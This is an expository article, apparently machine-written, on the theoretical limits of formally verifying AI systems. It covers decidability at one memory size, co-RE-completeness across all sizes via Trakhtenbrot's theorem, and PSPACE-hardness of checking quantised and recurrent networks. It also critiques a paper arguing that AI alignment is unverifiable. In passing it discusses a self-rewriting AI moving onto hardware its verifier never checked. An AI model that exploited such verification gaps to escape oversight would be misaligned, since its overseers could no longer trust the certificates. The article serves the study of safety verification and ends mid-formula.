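# PSPACE-hardness and co-RE-completeness as limits on verifying AI systems across all finite hardware sizes

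## One finite machine and every finite machine: the two questions and the terms they need

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to processors, communication protocols and cryptographic code, and some researchers hope to apply it to AI systems, where testing covers only a small fraction of the situations a system may encounter. The theory of computation places limits on any such method, and these depend on the question asked. An algorithm can always determine whether a system is safe on a particular machine with a fixed amount of memory, though it may take longer than anyone could wait. But no algorithm can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is safe on machines of every finite size. A short program about prime numbers shows how the two questions differ.

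### The Goldbach program

In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach suggested in a letter to Leonhard Euler that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5. A program could go through the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and look for such a pair for each one. If it finds a pair, it moves on to the next number. If no pair works, it performs a forbidden action, such as wiping a disk. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses nearly the same program, with opening a safe as the forbidden action, to study whether fixed rules can vet the code that an AI assistant writes.

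The program now runs on a machine with n bits of memory, which it divides into eight equal registers for the numbers it is working on. (The program's code is stored elsewhere and does not count towards n.) Each register can hold numbers up to about $2^{n/8}$, and the program stops when the next even number no longer fits. A *configuration* is one such finite machine, with a fixed amount of memory, number of units and number format, together with its environment. Here only the memory changes, so there is one configuration for each n.

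The requirement that the program never wipes the disk is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite run. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because a run with no answer so far might still produce one.

The *fixed-size problem* is to decide, given a system, a property and one configuration, whether the property holds on that configuration. The *all-sizes problem* is to decide, given a system and a property, whether the property holds on every finite configuration in a stated class.

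Running the Goldbach program on one machine settles whether it ever takes the forbidden action, and the same is true of any program. A memory of n bits can be in $2^n$ states, and the program can be at any of a fixed number k of places in its code, so the machine has $k \cdot 2^n$ states. A deterministic machine that returns to an earlier state repeats itself from then on. Therefore, if the forbidden action has not occurred within $k \cdot 2^n$ steps, it never will.

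That is a guarantee in principle. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, checked every even number up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. This is the highest limit so far in a series of computations that began at $10^4$ in the nineteenth century, as Llorente-Saguer (2026) recounts in *GoldbachGPU*. Their result covers the Goldbach program on every machine of up to 495 bits. At 496 bits (62 bytes, roughly one line of typed text), the registers hold numbers up to about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, which is beyond the range checked. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the same program would reach numbers nearly five billion digits long. An algorithm can answer the fixed-size problem for the laptop, but nobody will ever see it finish.

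For a particular program, there may be a faster check than running it, but no such check works for every program. Pérez-Acle proves a version of this for time limits. If a rule concerns only the first T steps of a run, a checker can always decide whether a program obeys it, but any checker that is always right needs essentially all T steps on some program.

### Every n at once

If some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, a machine with enough memory to hold that number will wipe its disk. Otherwise, no machine will. So the program is safe for every n if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

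Goldbach's conjecture is still open as of early December 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of certain functions that govern how the primes are distributed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a full machine check of the proof. Li and Liu (2026), in *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets*, explain that the hypothesis implies that at most about $\sqrt{N}(\log N)^3$ of the even numbers up to N are not sums of two primes. That share tends to zero as N grows, but a single exception is enough for the program. Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, offer a short proof of the full conjecture, but it fails. They use induction on n to prove a claim about the limit,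 which is not a claim about any individual n, and they treat approximate equalities between counts as exact.

Suppose somebody tries to settle the all-sizes question by running the program with n = 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. If the conjecture is false, n eventually becomes large enough for the smallest exception and the forbidden action occurs, which proves that the program is unsafe. If the conjecture is true, the experiment never ends, because a clean run at one size doesn't rule out the forbidden action at larger sizes. Pérez-Acle ran bounded tests on the safe-opening version, from ten steps to a million, and it passed them all.

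Two classes of problems, RE and co-RE, capture this asymmetry. A *decision problem* is a set of yes-or-no questions, usually infinite, with one question for each possible input. The problem is *decidable* if a single algorithm answers every question correctly in finite time. It is in *RE* if an algorithm can confirm every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. It is in *co-RE* if an algorithm can confirm every no answer but may run forever when the answer is yes. A problem in both classes is decidable because one can alternate between the two algorithms until one stops. The all-sizes problem for safety properties is in co-RE because checking one size after another eventually confirms any no answer.

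The *halting problem* helps settle whether any method other than trying sizes could confirm every yes. It asks whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Suppose an algorithm D decided it. Then one could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G loops if D answers yes and halts if D answers no. When G runs on its own code, either answer from D is wrong, so D cannot exist. Halting is in RE, because one can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. Non-halting is not in RE, because if it were, running the searches for halting and non-halting in parallel would decide the halting problem.

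Applying this to safety requires a *reduction*, a computable translation of one problem into another that preserves the yes or no answer. Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that simulates M on w in whatever memory it has, performs the forbidden action if the simulation halts, and stops without performing it if the memory runs out. If M halts on w, it uses only a finite amount of memory, so the new program is unsafe at some n. If M never halts on w, the new program is safe at every n. A method that could confirm all-sizes safety for every safe program could therefore confirm non-halting for every program that never halts on its input, and no such method exists. Pérez-Acle uses the same translation for programs with unlimited memory. The answer is the same in both settings because any forbidden action happens after finitely many steps, and so within some finite memory.

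Adding more rules does not close the gap. Pérez-Acle shows that any finite rulebook that clears programs on machine-checkable evidence, and never clears an unsafe one, fails to clear some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. For requirements that are not safety properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm all the violations either when memory is unlimited.

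It is still possible to prove a particular program safe at every size. Suppose the Goldbach program instead looks for an odd number greater than 5 that is not the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott proved in 2013 that no such number exists, so this version is safe on every machine, and no one had to test each machine. But a proof has to be about the right statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) contains a deliberately flawed version of Goldbach's conjecture, written in the proof language Lean, that uses a truncated difference in place of an exact equation. The pair 3 and 3 then counts as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Lean's checkers correctly accepted the proof, but it has no bearing on Goldbach's actual conjecture.

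### Time and memory

A problem counts as decidable however much time or memory an algorithm needs to solve it. Computer scientists classify decidable problems by how that time or memory grows with the length of the input.

*P* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the input length, such as its square or cube. *P* is the usual stand-in for "feasible", and a verifier that runs in polynomial time is called *tractable*.

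*NP* is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, though finding the certificate may take longer. One example is deciding whether a given even number is the sum of two primes. The certificate is the pair of primes, and checking it takes an addition and two primality tests, which are fast even for numbers with thousands of digits.

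*PSPACE* is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length, however long the computation takes. The check described above stays within this memory limit even though it simulates a machine for exponentially many steps ($k \cdot 2^n$), because it needs only n bits to simulate the machine and about n more to count the steps.

*NEXPTIME* is the counterpart of NP on an exponential scale: the certificate may be exponentially long, and so may the time for checking it.

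Each of these classes contains the one before it. P is known to be smaller than NEXPTIME. Most researchers believe P is also smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

Complexity is measured against input length, so the way the input describes a machine may change the problem's complexity class, even when the machine and the work of checking it stay the same. If the input describes the machine bit by bit, a memory of n bits makes the input at least n symbols long. If the input gives only the number n in decimal digits, a million bits of memory take seven symbols to write down, and a check that uses n bits of memory uses an amount exponential in the input length.

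A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. For NP, PSPACE and NEXPTIME, the reduction must run in polynomial time, since otherwise it could solve the original problem itself. A polynomial-time algorithm for a *PSPACE-hard* problem would therefore put all of PSPACE inside P. Non-halting is *co-RE-complete*, and so is the all-sizes problem for arbitrary programs, by the reduction from M and w.

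### What has to vary

Hardness and undecidability are properties of families of questions rather than single questions. Whether one particular machine has one particular property is a single yes-or-no question, so one of two trivial algorithms (print "yes" or print "no") answers it correctly. We may not know which one, but that doesn't make the question computationally hard. For the same reason, the all-sizes question about the Goldbach program is open but not undecidable.

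An infinite family of questions can still be computationally easy. One example is whether the Goldbach program is safe with n bits of memory, for each n. If the program is safe at every n, the answer is always "yes". Otherwise there is a smallest n at which it fails, and it also fails at every larger n, because with more memory it still reaches the same counterexample. An algorithm that always answers "yes" or compares n with one fixed number can therefore answer every question almost instantly, but nobody knows the number or whether there is one. For a family to be hard in the technical sense, more than the memory size has to vary.

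| What varies | The question | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Is the Goldbach program safe with 400 bits? | One question; the answer is yes |
| The size | Given n, is the Goldbach program safe with n bits? | In P, by an algorithm nobody can yet identify |
| The property | Given a formula built with "for all" and "there exists", is it true when its variables range over 0 and 1? | PSPACE-complete |
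| The program and the size | Given a program and a memory written out bit by bit, is the program safe there? | PSPACE-complete |
| The program, with all sizes at once | Given a program, is it safe for every n? | co-RE-complete |

A claim that "verifying AI is PSPACE-hard" or "undecidable" is incomplete unless we specify which systems, properties and sizes the problem covers. Shrinking this family of cases can make the problem easier, sometimes much easier. Hardness also describes the worst cases in a family. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction came from programs built to cause it and hardly ever from typical ones.

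Logicians knew both kinds of hardness long before anyone applied them to AI. In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* combined them to claim that no verifier of a general AI system can be infallible, complete and tractable, because checking one finite environment can be PSPACE-hard and checking all of them is co-RE-complete. He calls the pair "unverifiability", a term from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had used it more loosely in 2017.

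## Every finite size: Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the claim built on it

The part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument that covers all finite hardware sizes relies on a theorem that the Soviet logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true under all interpretations. Trakhtenbrot proved that the problem is still undecidable for finite interpretations alone. His theorem is about logic, so applying it to AI takes an extra step, in which finite mathematical objects represent pieces of hardware. The theorem is beyond doubt, but this step is the weak point of the argument.

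### Finite structures

A *finite structure* is a finite, non-empty set of elements with named relations on it. For example, the elements could be three computers, with a relation E where E(x, y) means that x can send messages to y. *First-order logic* (FO) describes such structures using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", where the last two range over the elements. The sentence $\forall x\,\exists y\,E(x,y)$ means that every computer can send messages to some computer. It is true if the three computers are linked in a ring, and false if one has no outgoing link. A structure in which a sentence is true is called a *model* of that sentence, which is unrelated to the term "AI model".

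A sentence is *finitely satisfiable* if it has at least one finite model, and *finitely valid* if it is true in every finite structure. A sentence is therefore finitely valid exactly when its negation is not finitely satisfiable. Some finitely valid sentences are false in infinite structures. For example, "If < is a total order, then there is a largest element" is true in every finite structure but false for the natural numbers.

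Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is finitely satisfiable, if sentences may use at least one binary relation (a relation between pairs of elements, like E). Finite validity is also not in RE, because no algorithm can confirm every finitely valid sentence without also confirming others.

### A run drawn as a grid

The standard proof, given in the lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory* (2025), translates the halting problem into a question about finite structures. It uses *Turing machines*, which can carry out any computation but are simple enough to describe in a few lines of logic. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a rule specifies what the machine writes, which way the head moves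 and which state comes next. The machine halts when it enters the state Stop. We can assume the tape has a first cell but no last one. We can also assume every cell holds 0 at the start, since a machine can write any input it needs in its first few steps.

Consider a machine that starts in state A at the first cell. In state A, reading 0, it writes 1, moves right and enters state B. In state B, reading 0, it writes 1, moves left and enters Stop. It never reads a 1, so its other rules do not matter. It halts after two steps, and its whole run fits in a small grid with a row for each moment and a column for each cell. Bold type marks the head's position.

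| Time | State | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| 2 | Stop | **1** | 1 | 0 |

A finite structure with the elements 0, 1 and 2 can record this grid. The three elements number both the rows and the columns, since the head cannot get past cell 2 in two steps. The relation < orders them. C(t, p) means that cell p holds a 1 at time t, and is true of the pairs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). H(t, p) means that the head is at cell p at time t, and is true of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Each state has a unary relation, which applies to single elements. A is true of time 0, B of time 1 and Stop of time 2.

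### The sentence for a machine

Given the rules of any machine M, one can mechanically write a sentence $\varphi_M$ whose finite models are exactly the records of completed runs of M. It joins four blocks with "and":

1. Order: < is a total order, and at each time the head is at exactly one cell and the machine is in exactly one state.
2. Start: at the first time, the machine is in state A, the head is at the first cell and every cell holds 0.
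3. Transitions: each row follows from the one before it by M's rules, and cells away from the head keep their contents.
4. Halting: the machine is in Stop at the last time and at no earlier time.

First-order logic can define "first", "last" and "next" from the order. For instance, t + 1 is the element above t with nothing in between. The rule for state A reading 0 then becomes

$$\forall t\,\forall p\,\bigl[A(t)\wedge H(t,p)\wedge\neg C(t,p)\;\rightarrow\;B(t+1)\wedge H(t+1,p+1)\wedge C(t+1,p)\bigr].$$

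Suppose M halts after T steps. The structure with elements 0 to T that records M's run satisfies all four blocks, so $\varphi_M$ has a finite model.

Now suppose that some finite structure is a model of $\varphi_M$, and number its elements 0, 1, ..., n in order. Block 2 makes row 0 M's starting position. Block 3 makes each later row the one that M's rules produce from the row above, so the rows reproduce M's run. Block 4 puts the machine in Stop in row n, so M halts after n steps. This half of the proof needs the structure to be finite. In an infinite order with a last element, counting up from the first row may never reach the last one, so the last row need not belong to M's run.

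If the rule for state B instead makes the machine write 0, move right and stay in B, the machine moves along the tape forever and never halts. In a grid with three rows, the states are then A, B and B, which violates block 4. Changing the last state to Stop violates block 3, because the row above leads to B. Longer grids only add more rows in state B, and in a grid with a single row the machine would have to be in A and Stop at once. No finite grid works, so $\varphi_M$ has no finite model.

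So $\varphi_M$ has a finite model exactly when M halts, and its negation $\neg\varphi_M$ is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can confirm every case of non-halting, so none can confirm every finitely valid sentence. In *Turing Machines and Finite Models*, a chapter of his textbook, Leonid Libkin refines the same encoding to characterise NP.

The sentence $\varphi_M$ uses several relations, but the theorem needs only one binary relation. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, proved this stronger form and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. They started from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about dominoes that each have a string on the top and a string on the bottom. The goal is to decide whether copies of the given dominoes can be laid in a row so that the tops and the bottoms spell the same string.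 The dominoes 1/10 and 01/1 have a solution, because laying them in that order spells 101 on both sides. No algorithm solves every such puzzle. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling turned each puzzle into a sentence that has a finite model exactly when the puzzle has a solution, then merged the relations step by step until one was left.

With only unary relations, finite satisfiability is decidable. As the University of Washington slides explain, n unary relations sort the elements into at most $2^n$ kinds, and a sentence with k variables cannot distinguish between large counts of elements of the same kind. If such a sentence has a model, it has one with at most $(k+1)2^n$ elements, so an algorithm can try every structure up to that size. For three relations and five variables, the bound is 48 elements. Unary relations can label elements but cannot put them in sequence, which is necessary to form a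 grid.

### What a verifier can and cannot confirm

If a sentence is not finitely valid, a search will eventually find a finite structure where it is false. There are finitely many structures of each size. With one binary relation on n elements there are $2^{n^2}$, which gives 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 for the first four sizes. An algorithm can go through them in order of size and evaluate the sentence on each, trying every element for each "for all" and "there exists". Finite validity is therefore in co-RE, as Suciu (2018) points out in *Finite Model Theory*. It is also co-RE-complete, because non-halting is co-RE-complete and reduces to it.

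Kurt Gödel had proved in 1929 that first-order logic has a proof system in which every sentence true in all structures, finite and infinite, has a proof. An algorithm can confirm that a sentence is true in all structures whenever it is, but no algorithm can do the same for every sentence that is false in some structure. The reverse holds when only finite structures count, because an algorithm can then confirm every case of falsehood but not every case of truth in all of them. This supports part of Gumbau Mezquita's case, since real computers being finite does not by itself make safety decidable if the guarantee has to cover finite computers of every size.

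Suppose a sentence expresses a safety claim about every structure in some class. If the claim is false, there is a finite structure in which the bad event occurs, and anyone can check it. But there is no general way to tell how far to search for it. The University of Washington slides show that no computable function of a sentence's length bounds the size of its smallest model. Even a small machine can require a long search. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the longest-running five-state, two-symbol machine that halts when started on a blank tape takes 47,176,870 steps. Its sentence $\varphi_M$ (adjusted for a tape that extends both ways) would fit on a few pages, but its smallest model has about 47 million elements. The claim that this machine never halts is false, but it holds in every smaller grid.

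Proof systems have the same limit as the finite rulebooks described earlier. If a system had machine-checkable proofs of all the finitely valid sentences and no others, an algorithm could confirm every such sentence by checking all possible proofs in turn, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out. So any system with machine-checkable proofs that proves only true claims leaves some true all-sizes claim unproved, though another system may prove it.

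Many individual claims can still be proved. The machine that moves right forever never halts, and the proof is one line: no rule it uses leads to Stop. Claims about real programs can also be proved when programmers write them with a proof in mind. A verifier that never passes an unsafe system is *sound*, and one that passes every safe system is *complete*. No algorithm can be both for the all-sizes problem in general, but a sound verifier can still pass many systems.

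For some purposes that is enough. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must admit certain programs and reject all forbidden ones, but may also reject other safe programs. It can do this exactly when some set contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, and an algorithm can confirm that a program is in the set when it is. A company that needs to certify one system, and can choose how to build it, is in a better position than a gatekeeper that must judge any program it is given.

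Trakhtenbrot's theorem limits what database query optimisers can do. A relational database is a finite structure, and a query is close to a first-order formula. If a query returns nothing on any possible database, the software could skip it to save time. Pichler (2011), in *Database Theory*, uses the theorem to show that no algorithm recognises all such queries, though optimisers can still catch many of them.

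A similar dispute about AI arose in 2021, when Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the halting problem that nobody can ensure that a superintelligent system will do no harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that this does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

### Finite structures as hardware

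Gumbau Mezquita has revised his paper since June 2026. Pérez-Acle cites a third version under a new title, *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*, which drops the words "AGI" and "alignment". The theorem numbers and arguments below are from the second version, from July.

He argues against "Universal Finite Verification", his name for the idea that AI becomes verifiable once we confine it to finite machines. His Theorem 4 is Trakhtenbrot's theorem. He interprets the finite structures as hardware configurations, so a sentence true in every finite structure becomes a safety certificate for all hardware. By Corollary 2, checking a sentence in one fixed structure is decidable, but checking it in all of them is not. He argues that an AGI needs a guarantee covering all configurations, because a system that rewrites itself may end up on one that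 nobody has checked.

Theorem 6 restates this for an agent M and a specification φ. Its first clause concerns the cost of checking a single structure. The second clause defines universal verification as

$$\text{UnivVerify}(M,\varphi)\iff\forall A\in\mathcal{F},\ (M,A)\models\varphi,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains all "ordered finite models representing hardware and operational environments", and the right-hand side means that M satisfies φ on each of them. He states that this problem is co-RE-complete.

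The specification here is written in partial fixed-point logic (PFP), which adds unrestricted iteration to first-order logic. The problem is still co-RE-complete. PFP includes every first-order sentence, so the problem is at least as hard as before, and an algorithm can still evaluate a PFP sentence on any one finite structure, so the search for violations still works. Requiring the structures to have an order doesn't change this, because $\varphi_M$ already needs one.

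His proof of Theorem 4 follows the route above but has two gaps. The four blocks he lists omit the condition that the machine is in only one state at a time. Without it, one can take the first few rows of a run that never halts and mark the last row as Stop in addition to its real state. This satisfies all four blocks, so $\varphi_M$ has a finite model even though M never halts.

The other gap is in how he represents time. He uses a relation for "next" instead of an order, and lets the halting state occur at any time. But no first-order sentence about "next" alone can rule out extra moments that form a closed loop separate from the real run, and the halting state could occur on that loop. The University of Washington proof avoids this by putting the halting state at the last moment, which has no successor and so cannot be on a loop. Both gaps are easy to repair, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem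 does not depend on them.

### Whether the reading holds

A more serious difficulty is that "every finite structure" does not mean "every hardware configuration." In the proof, a finite structure is the record of a run, and its elements are moments and tape cells. A structure with more elements is therefore a longer record rather than a computer with more memory.

Most finite structures do not record a run of a machine. For the machine that halts after two steps, $\varphi_M$ uses three binary relations and three unary ones. On three elements, there are $2^{36}$ ways to fill these in, or about 69 billion. Only six of them satisfy $\varphi_M$, and those are the same grid with its elements named in different orders. In the others, the head may be in two places at once, or time may run in a circle. A claim about all finite structures covers these too, though no engineer would want a safety certificate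 for them.

A sentence can exclude unwanted structures by taking the form "if this structure describes a machine of the right kind, then the machine is safe". Finite validity is therefore at least as hard as any all-sizes problem expressible in this way, but some of those problems are easier. If we allow only structures with up to a million elements, there are finitely many to check and the problem is decidable. It can also be decidable when there are infinitely many. Around 1960, Julius Richard Büchi, Calvin Elgot and Trakhtenbrot independently found results that imply an algorithm for deciding validity over all finite structures consisting of a total order and unary labels. Such a structure can record the run of a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Gumbau Mezquita argues separately that any infinite family of sizes is as hard as the class of all finite structures, a claim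 that needs checking against particular families, such as rings of processes.

No algorithm can confirm every safe program as safe at all sizes. This follows directly from the earlier reduction from the halting problem, without Trakhtenbrot's theorem. In that reduction, each n is the size of a machine's memory, so nothing else has to represent hardware.

That result, like Trakhtenbrot's theorem, is about an infinite family of questions. Theorem 6 begins with one agent and one specification. If both are fixed, there is only one question, as with the Goldbach program, and it cannot be co-RE-complete. The theorem's second clause makes sense only if the agent, the specification or both are inputs to the verifier. It then implies that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every input, but it does not imply that the answer for a particular AI system cannot be found.

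A defender of the argument could reply that a general AI is a special case, because a single system can carry out any program a user gives it. We can then keep the system fixed and vary the instructions w. If the system faithfully carries out whatever it receives, deciding whether the system, given w, avoids the forbidden action on machines of every size is co-RE-complete. This does limit anyone who wants to vet instructions one at a time.

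The usual safety requirement is that the system never performs a forbidden action, such as wiping the disk, whatever its instructions. A system that carries out every program it is given fails this requirement, because some programs wipe the disk. Suppose the system instead runs every program inside an interpreter that has no command for wiping the disk. It can still do any calculation, and if the interpreter works as designed, a short proof shows that the system never wipes the disk at any size. General computing ability is therefore compatible with a safety guarantee that covers every size, at least for an action that designers can identify and remove. Harms such as deceiving a user are much harder to specify, but that difficulty is separate from undecidability.

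Gumbau Mezquita bases the stronger conclusion on self-modification. If a system may rewrite itself as any program, then certifying its future amounts to certifying every program. This assumes a design that allows any rewrite, and designers can choose a more restricted one. He discusses letting the system act only when it supplies a proof of safety that a simple checker accepts. The checker can be sound, and its verdicts can cover all sizes if the proofs do. He notes that the system must then give up some safe actions because their proofs are too long or complex for the checker, which he regards as a sacrifice of generality. He also accepts that whether a particular system ever goes wrong in a way that its verifier misses is "an empirical question" that no universal theorem can answer in advance.

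## One fixed size: where PSPACE-hardness comes from

Safety is always decidable on a single finite machine, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. In the first clause of Theorem 6, Gumbau Mezquita states that checking an AI system in one fixed environment is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. He derives this from theorems that match logics with complexity classes. But this type of hardness has a simpler source unrelated to AI, which is that a short description can define a machine with an enormous number of states.

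### A device with 300 bits

A device with n bits of memory can have up to $2^n$ states, and engineers call this exponential growth *state explosion*. For n = 300, which is less than 38 bytes, that is roughly $2 \times 10^{90}$ states. A computer that examined $10^{18}$ states per second would need more than $10^{72}$ seconds to check them all, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Some devices use only a few of their possible states. For example, a device that always keeps its 300 bits equal uses only two. But it can be hard to find out which states a device can reach.

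Suppose the input describes the device as a circuit. At each step, the circuit computes the next n memory bits from the current ones and any signals from the environment. A second circuit flags bad states. The device is safe if no sequence of signals takes it from its starting state to a flagged one. Even a small circuit can have very long runs. A 300-bit binary counter needs only a few logic gates per bit, but counting from zero to all ones takes $2^{300}-1$ steps.

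If the environment sends no signals, one can run the device and count the steps, as with the Goldbach program. With signals, the run can branch at every step. A search could mark each state it reaches, but the marks alone would take up to $2^{300}$ bits. In 1970 Walter Savitch published a method that needs far less memory. To check whether a route of at most $2^k$ steps leads from state s to state t, the method tries every state m as a halfway point. For each m, it looks for a route of at most $2^{k-1}$ steps from s to m, then reuses the same memory to look for one from m to t. It splits each of these searches in the same way until only single steps remain, which it tests directly with the circuit.

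No route needs more than $2^n$ steps, since a longer one would visit some state twice. The method therefore needs about $n$ levels of halving, each storing three states. For $n = 300$, this takes about 270,000 bits of memory, or 34 kilobytes. The method can take around $2^{90{,}000}$ steps, because every level may try $2^{300}$ halfway points. But PSPACE limits only memory, so deciding whether the device can reach a bad state is in PSPACE. Deciding whether the device is safe is also in PSPACE, because the same method works with the yes and no answers swapped.

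Reachability is also PSPACE-hard. Any problem in PSPACE can be solved by a Turing machine that uses p memory cells, where p is polynomial in the input length. A circuit can simulate this machine one step at a time. For each cell, the circuit stores the symbol there, whether the machine's head is on the cell and, if so, the machine's state. The next content of a cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours, so the circuit consists of p copies of one small block. If we flag the circuit states in which the machine has answered yes, the circuit reaches a flagged state exactly when the answer is yes.

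The successive states of this device are like the rows of the grid in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. In that proof, the finite structure had to contain every row. The device overwrites each row with the next, so it can carry out a run of exponential length using only a polynomial number of bits.

The hardness depends on the compact description. If the input lists every state and transition, a simple search takes time polynomial in the length of the list, but for 300 bits the list would be too long to write down. In 1983, Hana Galperin and Avi Wigderson studied graphs given by compact descriptions. Programs are as compact as circuits, so reachability is PSPACE-complete for them too. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and software tools called model checkers decide reachability for many real circuits with more than 300 bits.

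### Neural networks with rounded numbers

A *quantised* neural network stores its numbers in a few bits each, so it takes less computing power to run. In a feedforward network, numbers pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the common ReLU design, outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A quantised network also rounds each result and caps it at the largest number the format allows. Verifying a network means deciding whether every input that meets one condition gives an output that meets another. For example, we may want to check that the network still recognises a handwritten 7 after any small change to the image.

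If we ignore rounding and both conditions consist of linear inequalities, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. The certificate for a violation is a list of the neurons that output 0. Once this list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a violating input, or show that none exists for that list, in polynomial time. But a network with 300 neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ such lists. Ignoring rounding is also risky. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed inputs that fooled a network after a verifier had proved it robust in exact arithmetic.

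In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the output condition is allowed to be a *bit-vector formula*, which applies "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings of bits. They proved this by reducing from the problem of deciding whether a formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true when each variable is either 0 or 1.

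One example is the formula "for every a there is a b that differs from a". The string 01 lists the two possible values of a. The network's input is another two-bit string, which gives a value of b for each value of a. The output condition requires the two strings to differ in every place. The input 10 differs from 01 in both places, so the formula is true. In the formula "there is a b that differs from every a", b must be the same in both cases, so the network must allow only the inputs 00 and 11. Neither differs from 01 in both places, so the formula is false. With k variables under "for all", there are $2^k$ cases, so each string has $2^k$ bits.

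The input gives the width in binary, so a width of $2^{300}$ takes only 301 digits to write, but no chip could store a number with $2^{300}$ bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that if the input instead contains the weights already written out in the machine's format, the problem is NP-complete, even with bit-vector formulas. A violating input then has polynomial length, and running the network once confirms the violation.

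If the width is given in binary and bit-vector formulas are allowed, Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers. Their algorithm reads the numbers bit by bit and stores the carries, which turns verification into a reachability problem for a compactly described device. The same holds for floating-point numbers if the exponent has a constant number of bits. For general floating-point numbers, the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, but its exact class is unknown.

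Henzinger and colleagues wrote that the additional hardness "really comes from the quantized neural networks", whereas Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the bit-vector formulas. The later results suggest that the hardness requires both bit-vector formulas and enormous widths. The evidence that the formulas are necessary is weaker. Alsmann and colleagues state that the problem stays NP-complete with linear conditions, even when the width is written in binary, but their proof assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time. At a width of $2^{300}$ bits, just writing out a rounded 1/3 would take exponentially long.

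For a single pass through a feedforward network in an ordinary number format, the relevant class is therefore NP, and verification is still hard in practice. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. For each image, their solver had to determine whether any small change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. At the smallest size of change, it settled all of the cases they checked, compared with 93% for the best earlier method. At four times that size, it settled 56%, compared with 1%.

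PSPACE-hardness returns at ordinary widths once a network has memory. A single neuron can compute "and" or "not": for bits x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, and ReLU(1 − x) swaps 0 and 1. A network can therefore reproduce any circuit. If its outputs become its inputs at the next step, it is a device with n bits of memory, and deciding whether a given output ever becomes 1 is PSPACE-complete. This needs neither bit-vector formulas nor huge numbers. It applies to recurrent networks and to AI systems that write notes for later steps. (Verifying quantised graph networks is PSPACE-complete too, as *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) shows, but there the input graph can have any size.)

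### Logics that match complexity classes

Gumbau Mezquita argues from *descriptive complexity*, which classifies problems by the logic needed to express them. First-order logic is too weak to express, in a single sentence, that a route of any length leads from one computer to another. A first-order sentence can express this only for routes up to a fixed length, such as three links.

*Least fixed-point logic* (LFP) adds a form of repetition. To find every element that can be reached from a starting element s, begin with an empty relation R and apply this rule again and again:

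$$R(x)\;\leftarrow\;x=s\;\lor\;\exists y\,\bigl(R(y)\wedge E(y,x)\bigr).$$

The first round puts s into R, and each later round adds the elements one link further away. LFP allows only rules that never remove anything they have added, so with n elements, R stops changing after at most n rounds. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi proved that, on finite structures with an order, LFP expresses exactly the properties in P.

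Partial fixed-point logic (PFP) also allows rules that remove elements. On the elements 0, 1, ..., n − 1, the following rule is a binary counter, where X(i) means that digit i is 1 and digit 0 is the lowest:

$$X(i)\;\leftarrow\;\forall j\,X(j)\;\lor\;\bigl(X(i)\not\leftrightarrow\forall j<i\;X(j)\bigr).$$

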